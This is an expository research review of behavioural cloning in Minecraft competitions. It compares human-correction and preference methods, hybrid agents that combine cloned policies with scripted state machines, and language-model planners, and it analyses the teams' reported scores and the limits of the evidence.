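Few published studies have tested human takeover on cloned Minecraft agents. The clearest example is *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Human-Driven Dynamic Dataset Augmentation* (2022). Malato, Jehkonen and Hautamäki had entered BASALT 2021 and noticed that their clones struggled to jump up steps and control the camera. Some kept tilting the view five degrees at a time until it showed only sky or grass.

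They trained an agent for the cave task by cloning and compared it with three versions that had further training:

| Version | Further training | Time spent stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | None | Stuck for very long periods in 14 of 20 games |
| Called DAgger | 15 games, with five passes through the data after each | Stuck most of the time |
| Human takeover | 15 games, with five passes through the data after each | Many short collisions, few long ones |
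| Takeover with immediate training | 58 games, with one update after each correction | Few collisions; never stuck in some games |

The last version, Malato and colleagues' own method, trains on each correction at once and then deletes it. They argue that corrections mixed into a large set of recordings have too little influence, and that storing and reloading so many images is slow. The risk is that the agent forgets what it learned from the recordings. Their agent did not forget how to explore, but it sometimes tilted its view from side to side as it walked, which they attribute to inconsistent corrections.

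Both takeover versions largely fixed the camera problem. When the version with immediate training reached a wall, it copied the human solution of turning almost completely around and walking on. It got stuck most often in ponds and swamps, although in the researchers' video it finds its way out of a pond, which the other agents usually need luck to do.

The study supports only the conclusion that a modest number of corrections can reduce the time a clone spends stuck. The researchers did not count how many caves the agents found, and an agent can keep moving for three minutes without finding any. All the test games began at the same point in one world, so the gains may partly reflect that terrain. The evidence comparing the two takeover methods is weaker still, because a person supervised almost four times as many games for the method that did better, although the amounts of added data were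 similar. The study is also weak evidence about DAgger itself, because the researchers describe it as taking its labels from the cloned agent, whereas Ross and colleagues take them from the expert.

### Why the competitions produced so little evidence

In the 2019 diamond competition, Kanervisto and colleagues ruled out DAgger because they had no access to an expert during training and the rules barred extra data. BASALT allowed human feedback, but Shah and colleagues report that none of the top teams in 2021 used it during training.

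The competition rules made human feedback awkward to use. The organisers retrained the leading entries, so a team could not rely on its own best player to give the feedback. It had to write a program that let a stranger do so, and in 2021 that person would have had at most 30 minutes of training. In 2022 the organisers supplied contractors, who connected to the program while the agent trained. Teams could also upload their own data, but only 30 megabytes, enough for about 600 uncompressed images at VPT's resolution.

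Teams could also use human feedback without anyone watching the agent play. Goecks and colleagues describe how KAIROS had people label still images in 2021 and trained a classifier on the labels. A script took the agent out of the water whenever the classifier detected that it was swimming.

### Preferences as an alternative

Three BASALT teams worked on preferences instead of corrections. A judge sees two clips, A and B, and picks the better one. A network then learns to give each clip a reward, R, such that

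P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clip A has a reward of 3 and clip B has a reward of 2, the network predicts a 73 per cent chance that the judge will pick A. The agent then practises to raise its reward. Judges can use preferences to express things that are hard to demonstrate, such as which waterfall is more beautiful. But a preference does not show the agent what to do, so if both clips show an agent stuck in a pond, choosing between them teaches it nothing about swimming. Preferences are also slow to collect for whole episodes. The judges of the 2022 competition spent about five minutes per usable verdict, so ten hours would produce roughly 110 verdicts for all four tasks.

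NotYourRL used a program instead of people to label its clips. The team's reward network predicted those labels with over 80 per cent accuracy, but the agent's play did not visibly improve. The program ranked every human clip above the agent's. If, for example, 60 per cent of the pairs compared a human clip with an agent's, a network that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would score 80 per cent. It would still be unable to distinguish the agent's good attempts from its bad ones, which the agent needs to improve. The result is therefore evidence against those automatic labels, but it does not show how well human preferences would have worked. Shah and colleagues expect that they would have helped.

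KAIROS collected human preferences in 2022. Its method, Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL), shows people pairs of videos of the agent made during training and learns a reward from their choices. According to Milani and colleagues, PIQL combines this reward with IQ-Learn, the method obsidian had used the year before. Training favours both actions like those in the demonstrations and actions that lead to preferred episodes. Two penalties keep the policy close to the demonstrations and to its own previous version. The agent averaged −0.36, with little variation between tasks, while the VPT baseline fine-tuned by plain cloning averaged −0.32.

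KABasalt also planned to learn a reward from preferences, after training its agent by imitation. The team spent much of its effort making VPT compatible with two existing libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning, and was still developing its system after the competition. Its average score was −0.38, and its worst was −0.57, in the cave task.

These scores show that neither entry clearly beat plain cloning within the competition's limits. They do not show that preferences made the agents worse, because the gaps of 0.04 and 0.06 from the baseline are too small to interpret, and Milani and colleagues report no version of either agent trained without preferences. They also do not report how many verdicts KAIROS collected, so the lack of a clear gain could be due to too little feedback, too little training or the method itself. Both teams won research prizes, but the advisers awarded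 these for ambitious ideas and did not require high scores. None of the three entries tested corrections. To compare the two kinds of feedback, a team would have to start from the same clone, spend the same number of hours on each kind, and count completed tasks in new worlds.

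## Combining learned behaviour with scripts

A hybrid agent learns what is hard to program, such as crossing rough ground, and follows hand-written rules for steps that are rare but easy to describe, such as emptying a bucket. Hybrid agents won BASALT in 2021 and 2022. In their report on the 2021 diamond competition, Kanervisto and colleagues explain that one if-then rule can handle crafting once the agent has the materials, but it is hard to write a rule for finding a tree and walking up to it.

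### A cloned lumberjack with a crafting script

The organisers gave teams in that competition's unrestricted introductory track a simple hybrid as a starting point. AIcrowd's *Behavioural cloning baseline for the Intro track* trains a small network for less than ten minutes on the tree-chopping recordings. The network receives the current image and chooses among seven actions: attack, walk, walk while jumping, or turn the view ten degrees in one of four directions. The program holds down the attack button whatever the network chooses, so the clone cannot release it partway through chopping a log.

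After 2,000 ticks (100 seconds), a fixed script takes over:

1. Craft planks four times, sticks twice and a crafting table once.
2. Look straight down, attack for a second, jump, and place the table underfoot.
3. Look up by one degree, because a bug prevents crafting while the player looks straight down at a table.
4. Craft a wooden pickaxe, take it in hand and dig down for 30 seconds to reach stone.

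This agent averages 8.6 points. An episode that produces a wooden pickaxe scores at least 19, so no more than 45 per cent of episodes can have produced one. One likely reason is that the script starts on schedule even if the clone has collected too little wood. Under Minecraft's recipes, the script needs three logs. With two, the agent makes a table but no pickaxe, then spends 30 seconds digging with its bare hands, which cannot yield stone. Having the clone chop until it had three logs would avoid this.

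### KAIROS and its state machine

KAIROS, the 2021 BASALT winner, used rules of this kind throughout. Its agent ran on a state machine, a program that moves from one named stage to the next when a set condition is met. Goecks and colleagues chose this design after plain cloning gave weak results. They had also tried an imitation method in which the agent practises in the game, but the large image input and the limit on computing time made it impractical.

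The agent's two learned parts were a cloned navigation policy for each task and the image classifier that detected when the agent was inside a cave. The team trained the classifier on 81,888 labelled frames and used it for all four tasks. Its 12 positive labels also included a mountaintop, animals, a wall too high to jump and an open space about six blocks square. A thirteenth label marked frames with nothing relevant in them, which made up 54 per cent of the total. Each label described a whole image because the team judged 64×64 pixels too coarse for locating objects within it.

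The rules hid the agent's position, so a third part estimated it from the agent's own actions. On each tick, which lasts 0.05 seconds, the program updated its map coordinates:

x ← x + 0.05 V cos θ, y ← y + 0.05 V sin θ

Here θ is the agent's heading, the sum of all its turns so far. V is its speed, which a Minecraft wiki lists as 4.317 metres a second for walking and 5.612 for sprinting. The program marked on this map each scene that the classifier recognised, so the agent could later return to animals it had passed. The estimate assumes that the ground is flat and that the agent moves whenever it presses forward. If the agent walks against a wall for five seconds, the map is off by about 22 metres. Goecks and colleagues could not reliably detect when this happened.

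The state machine combined these parts differently for each task:

| Task | What makes the script take over from the cloned policy | Scripted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | The inside of a cave | End the episode |
| Make a waterfall | A mountaintop | Add blocks for height, pour the water, walk away, turn round and end the episode |
| Pen animals | An open space | Repeat a player's recorded fence-building, walk to the nearest animals on the map, lure them back with food, leave the pen, turn round and end the episode |
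| Build a village house | An open space | Repeat a player's recorded house-building, walk away, turn round and end the episode |

The crudest kind of script replays a player's recorded key presses. These put each block in the right place only if the agent starts on similar ground, so one raised block in the ground could spoil a wall.

The design also separates acting from recognising. In *Learning Mobile Manipulation*, Watkins (2022), a member of the team, compares the classifier with a goal checker he had built for simulated robots navigating buildings. When the robots' policy had to choose a "done" action itself, it sometimes stopped too early or went past its target. Using a separate network to check for the goal raised the success rate by 20 to 50 percentage points.

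### What the learned parts added

Goecks and colleagues compared their hybrid with a plain clone, an "engineered" agent and the players in the competition's recordings. The engineered agent was the same as the hybrid, except that it moved randomly instead of using the cloned navigation policy. It still used the trained classifier, so comparing it with the hybrid tests only the navigation.

Seven raters made 268 judgements of paired videos. For each pair they chose which agent had done the task best, which had been fastest and which had behaved most like a person, or answered "none". These are the TrueSkill ratings for doing the task best, with their standard deviations:

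| Task | Clone | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 24.32 ± 1.27 | 24.29 ± 1.21 | 25.14 ± 1.19 | 32.90 ± 1.52 |
| Make a waterfall | 15.16 ± 2.10 | 23.16 ± 1.60 | 26.53 ± 1.39 | 24.39 ± 1.62 |
| Pen animals | 21.87 ± 1.94 | 23.56 ± 1.38 | 26.49 ± 1.48 | 33.89 ± 1.73 |
| Build a village house | 19.83 ± 1.92 | 25.81 ± 1.66 | 23.81 ± 1.55 | 39.05 ± 2.53 |
| All tasks | 20.30 ± 1.81 | 24.21 ± 1.46 | 25.49 ± 1.40 | 32.56 ± 1.85 |

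The hybrid clearly beat the clone, but its lead over the engineered agent could be chance. The uncertainties in the bottom row are plain averages of those above them. If errors on the four tasks are independent, the uncertainty of each overall rating is about half as large. The hybrid's lead of 5.19 over the clone is then about 4.5 standard errors, while its lead of 1.28 over the engineered agent is about 1.3 standard errors. Most of the gain over the clone therefore came from the scripts and the classifier that triggered them.

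Learning to navigate helped least in the cave and house tasks. In the cave task, the three artificial agents had almost the same rating, although one of them moved at random. Little of that task can be scripted, and the raters often saw no success. When they compared the clone with the engineered agent, they answered "none" 44 per cent of the time. In the house task, the agent that moved at random was rated two points above the hybrid, a gap of less than one standard error. Cloned navigation looks more useful for waterfalls and pens, where the hybrid led by about three points, though neither lead reaches two standard errors. A lead would make sense for waterfalls, since an agent that moves at random is unlikely to climb a mountain.

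The hybrid was rated higher than the human players on the waterfall task, mainly because some of the recorded players did not complete it and others spent a long time choosing a place. Raters preferred the hybrid to the human in 70 per cent of direct comparisons, but the 268 judgements were spread over four tasks and six pairings, so there were only about 11 for each pairing on each task.

The plain clone, trained only to imitate people, was rated the least human-like in every task. It scored 20.09 overall, against 26.02 for the engineered agent, 26.94 for the hybrid and 36.41 for people. Goecks and colleagues think this is because the clone lacked the scripted routine for getting out of water. A clone can press each key about as often as people do and still spend a minute stuck in the water against a bank, which no person would do. Raters may also have judged failed attempts to be less human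 regardless of how the agent moved.

The official results are consistent with this. According to Shah and colleagues, KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, by far the best score of any entry on any task. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, about the same as a typical entry, while obsidian, which finished second, averaged 0.74. KAIROS won by 0.06 overall because of its waterfall score, and that was the only task where a short script handles most of what the agent has to do.

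### GoUp and voggite

GoUp, the 2022 winner, divided the work in much the same way but with better components. The team noticed that all four tasks involve walking around, looking for a target and then doing something to it. According to Milani and colleagues, a version of VPT fine-tuned by cloning on the cave recordings moved the agent. Separate networks recognised caves, animals, flat ground and mountaintops, and a state machine switched control between the components.

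The team trained these recognisers on about 25,750 labelled images, less than a third as many as KAIROS used. The mountaintop classifier was trained on only 250 positive examples. Two of the recognisers located the cave or animal within the image, which KAIROS's classifier could not do. The larger images of the 2022 interface may have made this easier.

When GoUp's classifier labelled the ground as flat, a script checked this by making some test movements and comparing the images before and after. The script could then dig or place blocks to level the site, and if that failed, the agent looked for another. To build a house, the program used the image to identify which stage it had reached, then ran the matching routine for a pillar, a wall or a door. It corrected the direction the agent was facing with a standard method for finding straight lines in an image, so small errors did not build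 up from one wall to the next.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| voggite | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| VPT fine-tuned by cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Lower-scoring human player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |

(The text of the competition report gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which does not match its own leaderboard.)

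GoUp led the cloning baseline by about 1.5 points on waterfalls and houses, but by only 0.7 on caves and 0.5 on pens. An agent can make a waterfall or a wall by following a fixed series of steps once it has found a good site, but animals wander off, and a cave has to be found before any script is useful. These scores don't show how much the scripts contributed and how much the recognisers did.

Voggite, which placed third, used much less scripting. The team ran all the recordings through VPT once, stored its output for every frame, and trained a small policy on those outputs. This let them test changes quickly. The script only adjusted the policy's probabilities after trigger actions such as emptying the bucket.

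In an invented example, the policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.6, "place a block" 0.1 and everything else 0.3. Once the agent has begun to build, the program multiplies the probability of "forward" by a quarter and rescales the total to 1. "Forward" then falls to 0.27 and "place a block" rises to 0.18. The policy still chooses every action, so it can respond to what is on the screen but can also choose badly. Voggite's scores for pens and houses were close to average. The team had hoped to replace the hand-written adjustments with a method that learns when to change stage.

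### Diamonds without restrictions

The introductory track of the 2021 diamond competition produced the first diamonds in three years of the contest. The top two teams in that track had also entered the restricted research track.

The team X3 won the research track with 76.97 points and scored 442.38 in the introductory track. Its agent for the introductory track followed a behaviour tree, a branching set of hand-written rules that choose the next routine from the current situation. Only tree-chopping was learned, using an imitation method in which the agent also practises in the game. Other routines included attacking until the inventory changed or a time limit passed, levelling the view, and mining all the ore around any that the agent found. The program recognised certain blocks and dangers by their colour.

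X3's agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 per cent of runs and found a diamond in 10 per cent. Those rates imply an average of at least 485 points, so they are probably rounded or come from the team's own tests. X3's research agent made an iron pickaxe in about 4 per cent of episodes. The conditions differed too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

WinOrGoHome won the introductory track with 645.55 points and 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. Its agent learned entirely by reinforcement learning, with no behavioural cloning, from about 2.5 billion ticks of play. That is roughly four years of game time and over 300 times the research track's limit. The team built in human knowledge by choosing 20 useful actions, blocking some of them when they made no sense, and writing a more detailed reward that reflected which items depend on which. The same team's cloned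 agent scored 22.97 in the research track.

Kanervisto and colleagues found that agents in the research track often failed to make the wooden pickaxe, while the best agent in the introductory track did not. A script can guarantee that the agent tries the right command, and hand-designed actions lead the agent to try it often enough to learn it through practice. Both solve the problem that human players give some commands on only one tick in ten thousand.

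### Do scripts prove anything about learning?

The organisers of both competitions had hoped to reward methods that would also work on other problems. Shah and colleagues counted all four BASALT tasks towards the final score, partly to discourage hard-coding for particular tasks. Kanervisto and colleagues write that the high-scoring agents in the introductory track are less interesting to researchers because they do not generalise.

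The scripts support this criticism. KAIROS's map depends on Minecraft's walking speed, X3's colour rules depend on the game's textures, and the starter script's one-degree look upwards depends on a bug. A fifth BASALT task, such as building a bridge, would have needed another state machine and probably new labels. Obsidian used one learning method for all four tasks, changing little more than the action list, the inputs and some settings, and finished just behind KAIROS. A team with hundreds of tasks would have good reason to prefer obsidian's approach.

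When a hybrid agent fails, its developers can often see which part was at fault. If KAIROS's agent walks past a cave, they can tell from its log whether the classifier missed the cave or the navigation policy never faced it. The 2022 organisers reasoned this way when they suspected GoUp's cave detector. A plain clone is a single network, so when it fails to build a house, developers can't trace the failure to one part that chose the site or another that placed the blocks. With a hybrid, a team can also replace one part and measure the effect, as in the comparison with random movement and the earlier experiment in which scripting the crafting raised cloned diamond agents' scores.

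Being able to diagnose a hybrid agent does not make it easier to apply to a new task. A hybrid's score is good evidence that its split between learned behaviour and scripts works for that task, but poor evidence of how much an agent can learn from recordings. The score also leaves out the work people do to write, test and repair each script.

### Language models as the script-writers

Later systems reduce that work by having a language model write the plan. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes agents in which a planner chooses a goal or a target, such as a particular tree on the screen, and a separate controller carries out the movements. The controller is often a behavioural clone, and *WISE* (2026) traces such controllers from VPT through STEVE-1 to GROOT, which follows a reference video instead of written instructions. *WISE* adds a memory of places and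 events, which serves some of the same purposes as KAIROS's map.

Park and colleagues show that the planner can directly replace the state machine. In the two-dimensional game Crafter, they built one planner from a language model and another from hand-written rules, and used both with the same cloned controller. The language model outputs only commands to mine, craft or place a named item. It chooses the next command only after the last one has succeeded or failed.

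*MineEvolve* (2026) compares five such systems on 70 Minecraft tasks that involve making items, from wooden tools to diamond equipment. Four use STEVE-1 as the controller, and Optimus-2 uses its own. All five receive structured information about the game as well as images. The table shows success rates with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the planner.

| System | Wooden, stone and gold items | Iron, redstone, diamond and armour | All tasks |
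|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | 61% | 12% | 32% |
| JARVIS-1 | 72% | 25% | 44% |
| Optimus-1 | 75% | 31% | 49% |
| Optimus-2 | 76% | 36% | 52% |
| MineEvolve | 77% | 40% | 55% |

A better language model helped surprisingly little. Across the five models tested, DEPS's success rate varied by less than 4 percentage points and MineEvolve's by 6.5, whereas replacing DEPS with MineEvolve added more than 20 points with every model. Knowing the recipes is apparently not the main difficulty. *MineEvolve* attributes many failures to execution problems, such as blocked paths and menus in an unexpected state, but some of its other examples are planning mistakes, such as forgetting a prerequisite.

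MineEvolve's own method resembles the self-checking in GoUp's scripts. After each step of the plan, a monitor records whether the agent moved, what changed in its inventory and how far it got. If the step is unfinished and progress is too low, the program marks the agent as stuck, and the language model rewrites only the rest of the plan. For example, if the agent keeps moving near a block without collecting anything, the new plan may tell it to clear the way or take another route. If it cannot craft because it has no crafting table, the new plan adds a step to get one. If a remedy passes the program's checks, the program saves it for later attempts. The method automates the diagnosis that the hybrid makes easier, but the plan can only work around the clone's weaknesses. With the strongest planner, the agent still failed 60 per cent of the harder tasks.

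Speed is another reason to keep the two parts separate. *TaskFrame* (2026) trains its large model to break tasks into steps and leaves it out of the loop that chooses an action for every frame. The training reward distinguishes steps that must come in a certain order from steps that people tend to do in that order. For example, a player needs a pickaxe to get stone, but always gathering food first is only a habit. A planner that learned from human play could copy such habits, just as a clone copies pauses.

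Other researchers are recombining planning and control. *OpenHA* puts both into a single model and reports a higher success rate than strong specialised agents. Its training data still mix several kinds of action, from abstract commands to low-level control, so the model learns from people how to divide the work between them, a division that had to be written by hand for KAIROS and GoUp.
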